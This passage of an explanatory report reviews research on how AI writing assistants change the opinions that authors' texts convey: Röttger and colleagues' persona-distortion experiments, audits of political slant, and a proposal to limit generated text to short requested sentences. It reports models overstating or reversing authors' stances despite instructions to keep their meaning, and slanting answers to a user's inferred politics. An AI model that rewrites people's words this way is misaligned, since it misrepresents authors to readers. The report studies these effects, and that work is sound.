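Most people who wrote about the contaminated city used the chatbot's arguments but wrote their own sentences. An author who asks for a full draft or a rewrite lets the AI write the sentences too. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether the result still expresses the author's opinion, in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. For each writer, they collected two paragraphs on the same issue, one written by the writer alone and one by AI, and asked strangers what kind of person had written each.

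### Two paragraphs from each writer

In June and July 2025, the researchers recruited 1,501 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition was that COVID-19 vaccination should be mandatory for everyone eligible. The researchers had taken the issues from real conversations with chatbots and balanced the pool between left and right.

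For each proposition, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then expanded these into a paragraph of at least 100 words. The software passed only the rating, only the bullet points or only the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Models given a rating or bullet points had to write 100 to 150 words, while those given the paragraph had to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing its length.

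The writer then had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected her opinion. Finally, she chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone. She had already written her own, so choosing the AI version saved her no work.

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most edits were minor. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a measure of similarity to the original, where 1 means nothing changed. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63 percent of the 4,503 cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. The median writer rated the importance of her issue at 65 out of 100, so indifference to the issues doesn't seem to explain these results.

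The editing may have been light partly because AI text reads smoothly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They made substantially fewer changes to the AI abstracts, mainly because those were easier to read. Someone checking a political paragraph may likewise stop at an awkward sentence but pass over a fluent one that claims slightly more than she believes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when they have more at stake than their paid participants did.

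### Changes in readers' impressions

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs, and the researchers didn't tell them that AI had written any of them. Each reader judged ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's opinion, confidence, emotions, income and race. About ten readers rated each paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues define *distortion* as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through her own text and through her AI-assisted text. Their main analysis used the AI paragraphs as the writers had edited them. It left out cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, because she would be unlikely to publish the AI one. Including those cases gave similar results. The study compared paragraphs from the same person, so differences between writers can't explain the results.

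| Readers' impression | Change with AI, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Relevant to the issue | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.3 |
| Angry | −3.2 |
| Open to changing her views | −0.7 |

All 29 attributes showed a statistically clear difference, but with nearly three million ratings even a trivial difference can be. The change in openness is too small to matter, and the change in extremity is modest. If readers of the resident's own post placed her at 25 on a scale from complete opposition to complete support for free buses, a 4.3-point shift would put the AI version at about 21.

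The changes in perceived social background were larger. The odds that a reader would place the writer in a higher category of education were 5.3 times as high for AI paragraphs. For example, a 40 percent chance that a reader would think the resident had a degree would rise to about 78 percent. The odds ratio was 4.4 for a higher income and 4.1 for being a native English speaker, but only 1.1 for being White.

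AI also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings varied less for AI paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, making hesitant writers harder to tell from certain ones. Changing to another company's model would probably not have reduced the distortion much, since it averaged 8.4 points for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek.

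### How much of the opinion the author supplies

Distortion depended much more on what the writer gave the model. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, it averaged 10.2 points when the model received only a rating and 9.8 when it received bullet points listing the writer's reasons. When the model received a full paragraph, distortion averaged 5.9 points if told to "improve" it and 4.5 if told to "rewrite" it. Compared with giving only a rating, writing a full paragraph first removed about half of the distortion, and writing bullet points removed almost none.

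These averages combine clarity, anger and many other attributes, so they don't show how well the text preserved the writer's position. Bullet points distorted political extremity the most, perhaps because they contain a writer's reasons but not her doubts. Suppose the resident rates free buses at 35 and lists two reasons against them. A model given only the rating can infer that her opposition is mild, but one given only the reasons can't, and may turn them into a firm case.

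This seems to conflict with the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that the heaviest chatbot users wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position in some form, whereas participants in the other study could ask for an essay without taking a side. The heavy users may also have started with weaker opinions. Both results could be right if models tend to overstate an opinion when the author supplies one and to write a balanced text when she doesn't.

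### Whether AI expresses the author better

Calling these changes distortions assumes that the resident's own paragraph represented her opinion fairly. Many people find it hard to put an opinion into words, and she may care a lot about the bus timetable but write a flat, vague paragraph about it. If the AI version sounds more confident, it may be correcting that fault in her writing.

In 1,477 of the 2,835 cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph (52 percent of those cases and about a third of all cases), they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Writers are normally the best authority on what they think, and these writers could see both versions and change or reject the AI's.

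But their answers are weaker evidence than they appear. The instructions told each writer to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected her opinion, so submitting it already implied that it did. People can also misjudge whether a statement reflects their opinion, as the choice blindness experiments showed, and an AI paragraph that takes the writer's side but overstates the case should be much easier to accept than the reversed answers in those experiments.

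A better test is whether the AI paragraphs gave readers a more accurate picture of the writers. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI generally expresses people better than they express themselves, though not conclusive. The AI may have helped some writers even though accuracy fell on average. And if people describe themselves more modestly than strangers would, some added confidence could look like an error even when it was justified.

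The writers also objected to some of the AI's changes. The researchers asked them to rate how acceptable various effects of AI assistance would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Writers were happy to seem clearer (80.8) and more informative (72.5), but most didn't want to seem more politically extreme (35.0). They generally disliked changes to how readers perceived their opinions, emotions or social background.

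Röttger and colleagues describe a tension between these objections and the writers' behaviour, but the two may conflict less than they seem to. A writer comparing two paragraphs can easily see that one is clearer and more informative, but not that strangers would rate it four points more extreme, since that figure is an average over thousands of paragraphs.

Other experiments suggest that authors notice changes in their voice more readily than changes in their message. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) had 550 people reply to posts sceptical of vaccines. Some wrote alone, some had AI rewrite their drafts, and the rest wrote with AI from the start, using either an open-ended chatbot or a tool with preset functions. All participants then rated their own replies on seven-point scales.

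| How people wrote | Effective | Authentic in tone | True to their thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| AI rewrote their draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| With a tool with preset functions | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| With an open-ended chatbot | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |

All three groups that used AI thought their replies were more effective but sounded less like them. Only people in the open-ended chatbot group were clearly less sure that the reply reflected their thoughts. People who felt that a reply was true to their thoughts were somewhat more willing to post it, but whether it sounded like them made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for their other ratings.

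The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study also said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people felt less able to express their creative goals in an argumentative essay when AI did most of the writing.

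Editing can restore some of the author's voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised AI drafts to suit their style, and the results were more like their own writing, both in their judgment and by a computer measure. But someone who edits for style may not check whether the draft overstates her position, and fewer than a quarter of the AI paragraphs in the British experiment were edited.

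### Disclaimers

To test whether writers accept distorted paragraphs because they don't know about the distortion, Röttger and colleagues repeated the writing task in late 2025 with 669 new participants. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One notice warned that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another said it makes writing seem clearer and more relevant, and a third mentioned all four effects.

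Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8 percent of cases. None of the notices reliably changed either figure. Warnings about biased autocomplete hadn't reliably protected authors either.

The researchers go a little too far in concluding that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI text. Each group had between 154 and 185 writers, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about eight percentage points or more in the share of paragraphs edited. The notices also described what AI tends to do in general, so the resident could believe the warning completely and still not know whether the paragraph on her screen overstated her opposition to free buses. A more informative experiment would show her where readers placed her opinion after reading each version, and then ask her to choose.

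### Changing the model's output

Röttger and colleagues also tried to remove the distortion before the writer saw the text. They focused on political extremity and gave the models only bullet points, because that had produced the largest effect. Each of the 769 writers received one paragraph produced in the usual way and two produced with different remedies, and 2,543 readers rated the results.

The first remedy was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, saying that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's position. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this addition and 7.4 points without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, so the addition may have helped slightly, but most of the increase remained.

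The second remedy, *reranking*, is to generate several drafts and select one. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two *reward models*, programs that predict how people will rate a text. One predicted the position, from 0 to 100, that readers would see in an AI draft. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict the position that readers would have seen in her own paragraph. For each set of bullet points, the AI wrote ten drafts, and the software chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

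It measured extremity as distance from the midpoint of 50. If *s* is the predicted position of a draft and *t* is the predicted position of the writer's own paragraph, the mismatch is

δ = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|.

The software multiplies δ by 0.688 if it is positive, meaning the draft is too extreme, and multiplies its absolute value by 0.448 if it is negative, meaning the draft is too moderate. The first weight is larger because more writers had objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. The software then picks the draft with the lowest score.

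Suppose the second reward model predicts that readers would place the resident's own paragraph at 30, which is 20 points from the midpoint. A draft at 24 is 6 points too extreme and scores 4.1, while a draft at 38 is 8 points too moderate and scores 3.6. The software would choose the draft at 38 because it has the lower score, even though the draft at 24 is closer to her position. The formula also ignores which side a draft takes, so a draft at 70, in favour of free buses, would score a perfect zero because it is also 20 points from the midpoint. This probably matters little in practice, since the bullet points show the model which side the writer is on.

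Reranking reduced the average increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, despite large errors in individual cases. Predictions of how readers would see the writer's own paragraph were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion they were meant to correct. Some writers must therefore still have received drafts that were clearly too strong or too weak.

Writers preferred the reranked paragraphs to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent for ordinary AI paragraphs. Reranking also reduced some of the changes that writers wanted, shrinking the AI's boost to perceived confidence and clarity by about 27 percent each and its boost to perceived knowledge by 17 percent. Readers tended to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so choosing a less extreme draft usually meant choosing one that seemed less confident and clear.

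Röttger and colleagues suspect that this trade-off may be hard to avoid, and they point out that it gives companies little reason to build less distortive assistants. Their experiment shows the drawback of selecting drafts for only one attribute. A system that also rewarded clarity might find drafts that were both clear and faithful, especially if it had more than ten to choose from. Even without these changes, writers chose the reranked paragraph almost half the time.

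### Readers' trust and opinions

In June 2026, the researchers tested whether the AI paragraphs changed how readers behaved. They had 802 people each read four paragraphs. For each paragraph, readers received 20 pence and could give any part of it to the author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they gave and could decide how much to return, so giving more indicated more trust. Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more after reading an AI paragraph than after one a person had written alone.

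Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than the human ones did.

These advantages came mostly from cases in which the AI had greatly distorted readers' impressions of the writer. In those cases, the AI paragraphs gained 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. In cases with little distortion, they gained only 0.58 pence in trust and had no clear advantage in persuasion. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself.

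Another explanation that fits equally well is that readers responded to extra information in the AI versions, as people seem to do when they talk to persuasive chatbots. The researchers sorted the cases by their average distortion over 20 attributes, and by far the largest distortion was in how informative the text seemed. A case would score high if the writer's paragraph was vague and the model added facts and reasons. Under either explanation, an author who publishes the AI version gains influence from arguments she may never have considered.

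### Authors' attitudes afterwards

A text that reads as more extreme doesn't show that its author has become more extreme. The writers in the British experiments rated their agreement before they wrote, and Röttger and colleagues report no rating afterwards. Readers of the AI version might place the resident at 21 while she would still place herself at 30.

Her attitude could also have moved in either direction. She may find the draft's extra reasons convincing, or she may see her opinion stated in its strongest form and realise she doesn't hold it that firmly. The psychological theories mostly suggest a small effect, although self-perception could make it larger if she comes to see the paragraph as the best expression of her view, as many of these writers apparently did.

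No experiment seems to have given authors full drafts of their opinions and then measured whether their attitudes changed. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes, but their assistant offered only a sentence or two at a time. The nearest substitute is *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested a program that helps people write stories about how a policy might affect their own lives.

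The program used a participant's answers about her circumstances to write the opening of a story and plan what would happen next. In the story for one experiment, she had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the story for the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted her daily life. She continued the story herself, and the program suggested short continuations whenever she paused. One comparison group read a story by an expert on the same issue, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

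Among 894 people in the satellite experiment, those who wrote about the attack supported protective policies 0.67 standard deviations more than those who wrote about something unrelated, and 0.54 more than those who read the expert's story. Among 1,007 people in the science funding experiment, the corresponding differences were only 0.10, which could be chance, and 0.16. In that experiment, the effect on attitudes was close to zero among people who already knew something about the issue.

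The satellite result shows that people can change their views considerably after completing a story that AI began and planned. It doesn't show that writing caused the change, because the expert's story had different events and wasn't about the reader's own life. The contrast between the two topics is also uncertain, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced their two attitude questions with seven new ones for the second experiment. Participants also imagined a failed satellite, whereas most people want a full draft to argue for a position they already hold.

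Two additions to the British experiment would fill this gap. The researchers could ask writers to rate their agreement again a week after choosing a paragraph, and include a group that never saw an AI version. Without that group, any change in agreement might come from writers listing and explaining their own reasons before the model wrote anything.

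## Measurements of slant in AI editing and in published text

Researchers set up the assistants in the autocomplete experiments to favor one side. Most people write with ordinary assistants, and researchers can measure the slant of those without recruiting any authors. In an *audit*, they give a model thousands of requests or human-written texts, vary the issue and the instruction, and score the stance of each result. If the model was editing a human text, they also score the original and compare the two. Models choose words partly at random, so one slanted post about free buses could be a fluke, but 700 out of 1,000 would show a tendency.

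### Texts written from a short request

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* audit from requests for writing help in real chatbot conversations. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank, as in "write a blog about ___", and filled the blanks with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Eight models from 2024 answered each request five times, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also sorted all the answers by stance.

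A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version took the same stance. All eight models had one on more than 70 percent of the issues, but this overstates how often they took sides, because the researchers counted neutrality as a stance. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a default on 180 issues, but on 69 of them the default was a balanced text. The other 111 included domestic violence and racism, on which few people would want balance. More debatably, the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

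Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American visitors to a political website on 20 issues. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models differed from Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average and from Republican voters by about 0.8. On half the issues, they also seemed more extreme than either party's voters. But this comparison treats a share of texts like a share of voters, so the score shows how consistently a model takes a side but little about how strongly it does so. A model that wrote mildly favourable texts 95 percent of the time would score about as high as a population in which 95 percent of people were in favour.

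A model's default stance matters less when the author states her own. GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues when asked for a positive stance and on 197 when asked for a negative one. But it often added points for the other side, and it was harder to steer away from a strong default.

A newer audit, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences between models. It tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election, using 148,302 requests in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. With neutral requests, ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 proposals, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another. The widest gap was on a proposal to make health and education staff report undocumented migrants,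 where Grok averaged +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2 and the other five averaged −0.03.

These gaps between models are more informative than the scores themselves. One "neutral" request, for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asked for one side. No model wrote mostly critical texts about any proposal. The five models other than Grok leaned toward both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. They were probably following the wording, but that can't explain Grok's scores on the same proposals, −0.46 and +1.92. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking their automated stance labels against human judgments.

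Human ratings show a lean in the same direction as the American comparison. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants judged answers from current models, and every model except Grok received more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average. The lean varied by issue, and most models leaned conservative on a few.

An audit may still not show the slant a particular author would get. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on three standard questionnaires, but their answers shifted considerably when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. A chatbot may therefore slant its text differently when it has information about the user's politics than when the request is anonymous.

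### Edits to posts that people had written

A faithful editing assistant should leave the author's view alone, since she has already stated it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam tested whether models do this (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*). They used nine models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, mostly small ones that anyone can download. The models improved Twitter posts on six topics and turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics into posts, covering 13 different topics in all. The researchers instructed each model to keep the "user's voice and meaning".

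Five classifiers then gave each text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human texts on each side. Together they correctly identified the side taken in about 87 percent of the original Twitter posts and 90 percent of the arguments.

The models often moved texts in a consistent direction, and some texts ended up on the other side of the issue. The table shows how often this happened with one of Google's open models and the newest OpenAI model in the study. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the arguments, and the others come from the Twitter posts.

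| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
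| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Some reversals were misunderstandings. For example, one author mocked a warning about melting ice as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but a Mistral model took the sarcasm literally and wrote a sincere warning. Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis because few authors would publish one, but the slant remained. Gemma 3 12B moved the Twitter posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward "against".

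The size of these shifts is hard to interpret, because the score measures the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly its author feels. In one example, someone joked about being scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The AI version said the author was half convinced it was destiny, and the score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06, although neither version argues about atheism.

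A difference in style could push the scores in one direction, which random noise wouldn't do. If posts against feminism tend to be ruder than posts for it, a model that makes everything politer will seem to favour feminism. The researchers did find that adding a political viewpoint to the model's instructions moved the scores as expected, so the scores partly reflect opinion. Ratings by people would be better evidence, and the researchers recommend collecting them.

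The opinions that models gave when asked did not reliably predict the slant of their edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. For example, the models wrote favourable statements about atheism when asked, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

The company running a platform can also create a slant with a single instruction. The same researchers examined a feature on X in which Grok explains other people's posts. In the explanations of posts supporting abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's statements backed the post's position, compared with most of its statements about anti-abortion posts. The difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives". This feature affects reading rather than writing, but writing tools have hidden instructions too.

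Sandra Wachter, who worked on the study, told The Guardian that "we are learning other people's opinions when it is not their actual opinion", according to Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words*. She is concerned about readers, who can't see what the author first wrote.

### Student essays and peer reviews

In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness, the share of essays that were neutral was nearly 70 percent higher among heavy chatbot users than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays by people without a chatbot were neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users were those whose chatbot generated at least 40 percent of their text. There were only 27 of them, and they had chosen to use the chatbot that heavily.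 GPT-4o, rather than human readers, classified which essays were neutral.

Their second study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers later gave the same first drafts and comments to three commercial models, so they could compare the models' changes to each essay with the student's own.

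The models changed the text far more than the students did. Students changed the frequency of each type of word, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5 percent in most cases. When the models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and added 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. They also replaced personal experience with statistics and general logic. The same process would probably remove "my bus comes once an hour" from the resident's post.

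The researchers also converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its content, called an *embedding*, and plotted the embeddings on a map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction. The models' revisions had this effect to some extent even when the task was only to correct grammar.

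The grammar result warrants caution for two reasons. The models usually received the expert's comments along with the request, and some of those comments were about claims and evidence, so the instructions partly conflicted. This can't fully explain the result, because the models also made large changes without the comments. More importantly, an embedding reflects style as well as meaning, so a long arrow on the map doesn't show that an essay reached a different conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed conclusions and moved essays toward supporting self-driving cars, but they give examples instead of a count.

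The third study looked at reviews of scientific papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. A detection program had flagged 21 percent of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers chose roughly 9,000 papers that had both a human review and an AI-generated one, so a difference in scores couldn't be due to AI reviewers receiving better papers. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.

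AI-generated reviews were also 136 percent more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, while human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticise unclear writing. Some of this difference may come from the reviewers, since someone who hands a review to a chatbot may be busier or know less about the subject. It is still a real-world example of AI changing the topics people raise, even when they have professional reputations to protect.

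### Why AI text can seem both more neutral and more extreme

Heavy chatbot users wrote more neutral essays, but AI paragraphs made writers seem slightly more extreme to readers in the British experiment. The studies gave the models different information and measured different things.

| Study | What the model received | Who judged the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money | Whatever the participant typed, possibly only the question | GPT-4o | More essays in the neutral category |
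| British experiment on political paragraphs | The writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph | Human readers | Opinions further from the midpoint |
| Liu and colleagues | One of five positions, from strong agreement to strong disagreement | A second copy of the model | Moderate positions mostly became strong |

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for a given position in up to 100 words, then had a fresh copy of the model identify the position from the argument. They did this 100 times for each position on 112 debate topics. With GPT-5.4, the second copy identified strong positions at least 98 percent of the time and neutral ones 70 percent. It identified mild agreement and mild disagreement only about 14 percent of the time, and usually mistook them for the strong versions.

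This is some evidence that the other two results are compatible, since the model mostly stayed neutral when told to but had trouble expressing a mild opinion.

Part of the exaggeration came from the model reading the arguments. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon AI. When the model had argued for mild disagreement, the majority of these readers never judged the argument to be strong disagreement, but the second copy consistently did. This can't explain the British experiment's result, because that experiment used human readers, but audits in which one model judges another's text may overstate how extreme the text is. Liu's readers also found a worse failure. When GPT-5.4 was told to agree mildly that society should abandon AI, it wrote 20 arguments, and the majority read every one as disagreement.

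Both effects can appear in the same set of texts. Suppose ten residents write posts that are scored for slant from 0 to 100. Three posts are neutral and seven are 15 points from the midpoint, so the average distance from the midpoint is 10.5 points. With AI, five of the ten posts are neutral and five are 25 points from the midpoint. The number of neutral posts rises from three to five, but the average distance also rises, to 12.5 points.

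### Less variety in published writing

AI could narrow public debate even if the average opinion stayed the same. Abdulhai and colleagues cite several works, including Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), showing that texts written with AI grow more alike in style, even when the models come from different companies. In their own experiment, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster on the map, apart from everyone else's. The mapping method tends to exaggerate gaps between clusters, so the essays' closeness to one another is better evidence than their distance from the rest.

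AI revision changes stories about personal experience in a similar way. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that it made narrators sound more distant from events and replaced explicit reasoning with abstract interpretation, whether the request was to "improve" the text or only to "rewrite" it. A town council could lose important information if posts about missed appointments, late buses and a dark walk home became posts about affordability and efficiency.

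AI text is common enough for slant in AI editing to matter. Chavda found signs of AI text on one in ten sampled webpages, and the ICLR figure was twice as high. Neither figure is specific to opinion texts, and detection programs may miss a light edit that changes a conclusion.

However, a change in published wording doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have changed. Suppose posts to the council become more favourable to free buses over two years. Editing tools may have softened the opponents' posts while their opinions stayed the same. AI may also have made writing easier for supporters who used to stay silent, and each post could still express its author's opinion accurately. Or a successful trial in another town may have changed people's minds. Only the first explanation involves distortion, and none of them requires AI to have persuaded anyone. To tell them apart, researchers would need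 the original drafts and repeated surveys of the same residents. Similarly, a higher score in a generated peer review doesn't show that the reviewer thought more highly of the paper.

### How small shifts add up

The effect on public debate depends on how many texts AI edits as well as how far it moves each one:

average shift across all texts = share of texts edited × average shift per edited text.

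If residents send the council 1,000 posts, and AI edits 200 of them and shifts each of those 5 points toward free buses, the average across all 1,000 posts shifts by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. If AI edited 600, the average would shift by 3 points.

The same calculation works for reversals. Suppose half of all posts about feminism are in favour and half against, and authors on both sides have AI edit a tenth of their posts. The share in favour would rise from 50 to about 53 percent at Gemma 3 12B's reversal rates, and to about 50.9 percent at GPT-5.6 Luna's. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that authors publish edited posts that contradict their views.

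Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If half of the 200 edited posts moved 5 points toward free buses and the other half moved 5 points away, the average wouldn't change, although every edited post would misrepresent its author. Random shifts mostly cancel too. If each edit moved a post by about 10 points in a random direction, the average of the 200 edited posts would typically be off by only 0.7 points (10 divided by the square root of 200). But a shift that all the edits share moves the average by its full amount, however many posts there are.

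If AI exaggerated every opinion by pushing it 4 points further from the middle, the average in an evenly split town would not change, but the two sides would seem 8 points further apart. In a town where 70 percent opposed free buses, the average would also move 1.6 points toward opposition, so the majority would look stronger than it was.

The audits suggest that models share many slants. The least similar pair of models in *IssueBench* differed by 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers). Tsirtsis and colleagues also found similar slants across companies, perhaps because developers train their models on much of the same internet text. In Sweden, Grok would partly offset the other models on migration, but only in proportion to how many people write with it. If most people use two or three similar assistants, the assistants' slants will mostly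 reinforce each other.

Readers could then pass a slant on. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages her original opinion with the opinions in her contacts' posts. The weight she gives to her original opinion is λ. AI edits the posts, turning an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the position the AI would leave unchanged and *m* is how much of the author's own position survives. If everyone uses the AI, has the same λ, and exerts as much influence in total as she receives, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial shift multiplied by

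(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the town's average opinion of free buses is 40, the AI pulls posts toward 80, and *m* is 0.9. The average post initially moves 4 points, to 44. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the town's average opinion eventually rises by about 7.6 points.

In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, 60 percent of whom used the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. A multiplier that large requires people to be very easily influenced, giving their contacts' posts at least about nine times the weight of their own original opinion (λ of about 0.1 or less in the formula).

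Even with a λ of 0.3, the simulation assumes more influence than the persuasion experiments measured. A resident at 40 whose contacts' posts averaged 60 would move 14 points, to 54, in one step, whereas readers in those experiments moved two to seven points after reading a message written to convince them. The simulation also assumes that people keep seeing slanted posts and never learn to discount them. It shows how a small slant could grow, but the multiplier for a real town is unknown, and the researchers suggest measuring it with a large study on an actual platform.

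## The proposal to keep generated text short and produce it only on request

An assistant's slant affects public debate less when authors use less of its text. Developers can try to remove the slant from the model, but they can also restrict the writing tool. One proposal would limit a tool to generating about a sentence at a time, and only when the author requests it with a key or button. This would rule out the automatic suggestions in the autocomplete experiments and the full drafts in the British experiment on political paragraphs.

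### Who has proposed it

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, give the most exact version of this proposal. They built an editor for professional writing with a button labelled "Ask AI". When the author clicks it, one sentence of at most 30 tokens (about 22 English words) appears at the cursor in light grey. The author can accept the sentence up to the next punctuation mark, or ignore it and keep typing. They advise other designers to avoid automatic completions and to offer several paragraphs only when the author explicitly asks for them, with exceptions for routine documents and for people who need automatic help because of a disability. They aimed to protect authors' feeling that the text is their own, and mention influence on opinions only as background.

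Designers kept suggestions short well before people worried about authorship. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* that most tools offered a word or two because reading anything longer could take more time than it saved. Language models then made longer suggestions worth reading, so designers now have to decide how long suggestions should be.

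Others have each adopted a different half of the proposal. Bedor, in *how i use ai to help me write*, describes a standing instruction that AI agents should not edit the content of blog posts "unless explicitly instructed", but sets no limit on length. The forum LessWrong limits the amount of generated text but not who initiates it. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors may let a model edit a post lightly, but must put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block. One of the site's administrators put the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The post gives a practical reason for the rule, which is that when a reader asks why an author is so confident about a claim, the author may realise that the model wrote it and that she isn't confident at all.

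The full proposal assumes that influence an author didn't choose is worth limiting, that longer text brings in more claims she didn't choose, that unrequested text arrives before she has formed a thought, and that short, requested text keeps most of the benefit of having an assistant.

### Good co-authors also change minds

People who write together constantly influence each other, often for the better. Suppose the resident shows her post to a friend who works at the clinic, and the friend tells her how many patients miss appointments because of the bus fare. She might drop her opposition to free buses as a result, and few people would want a rule that limited the friend to 22 words.

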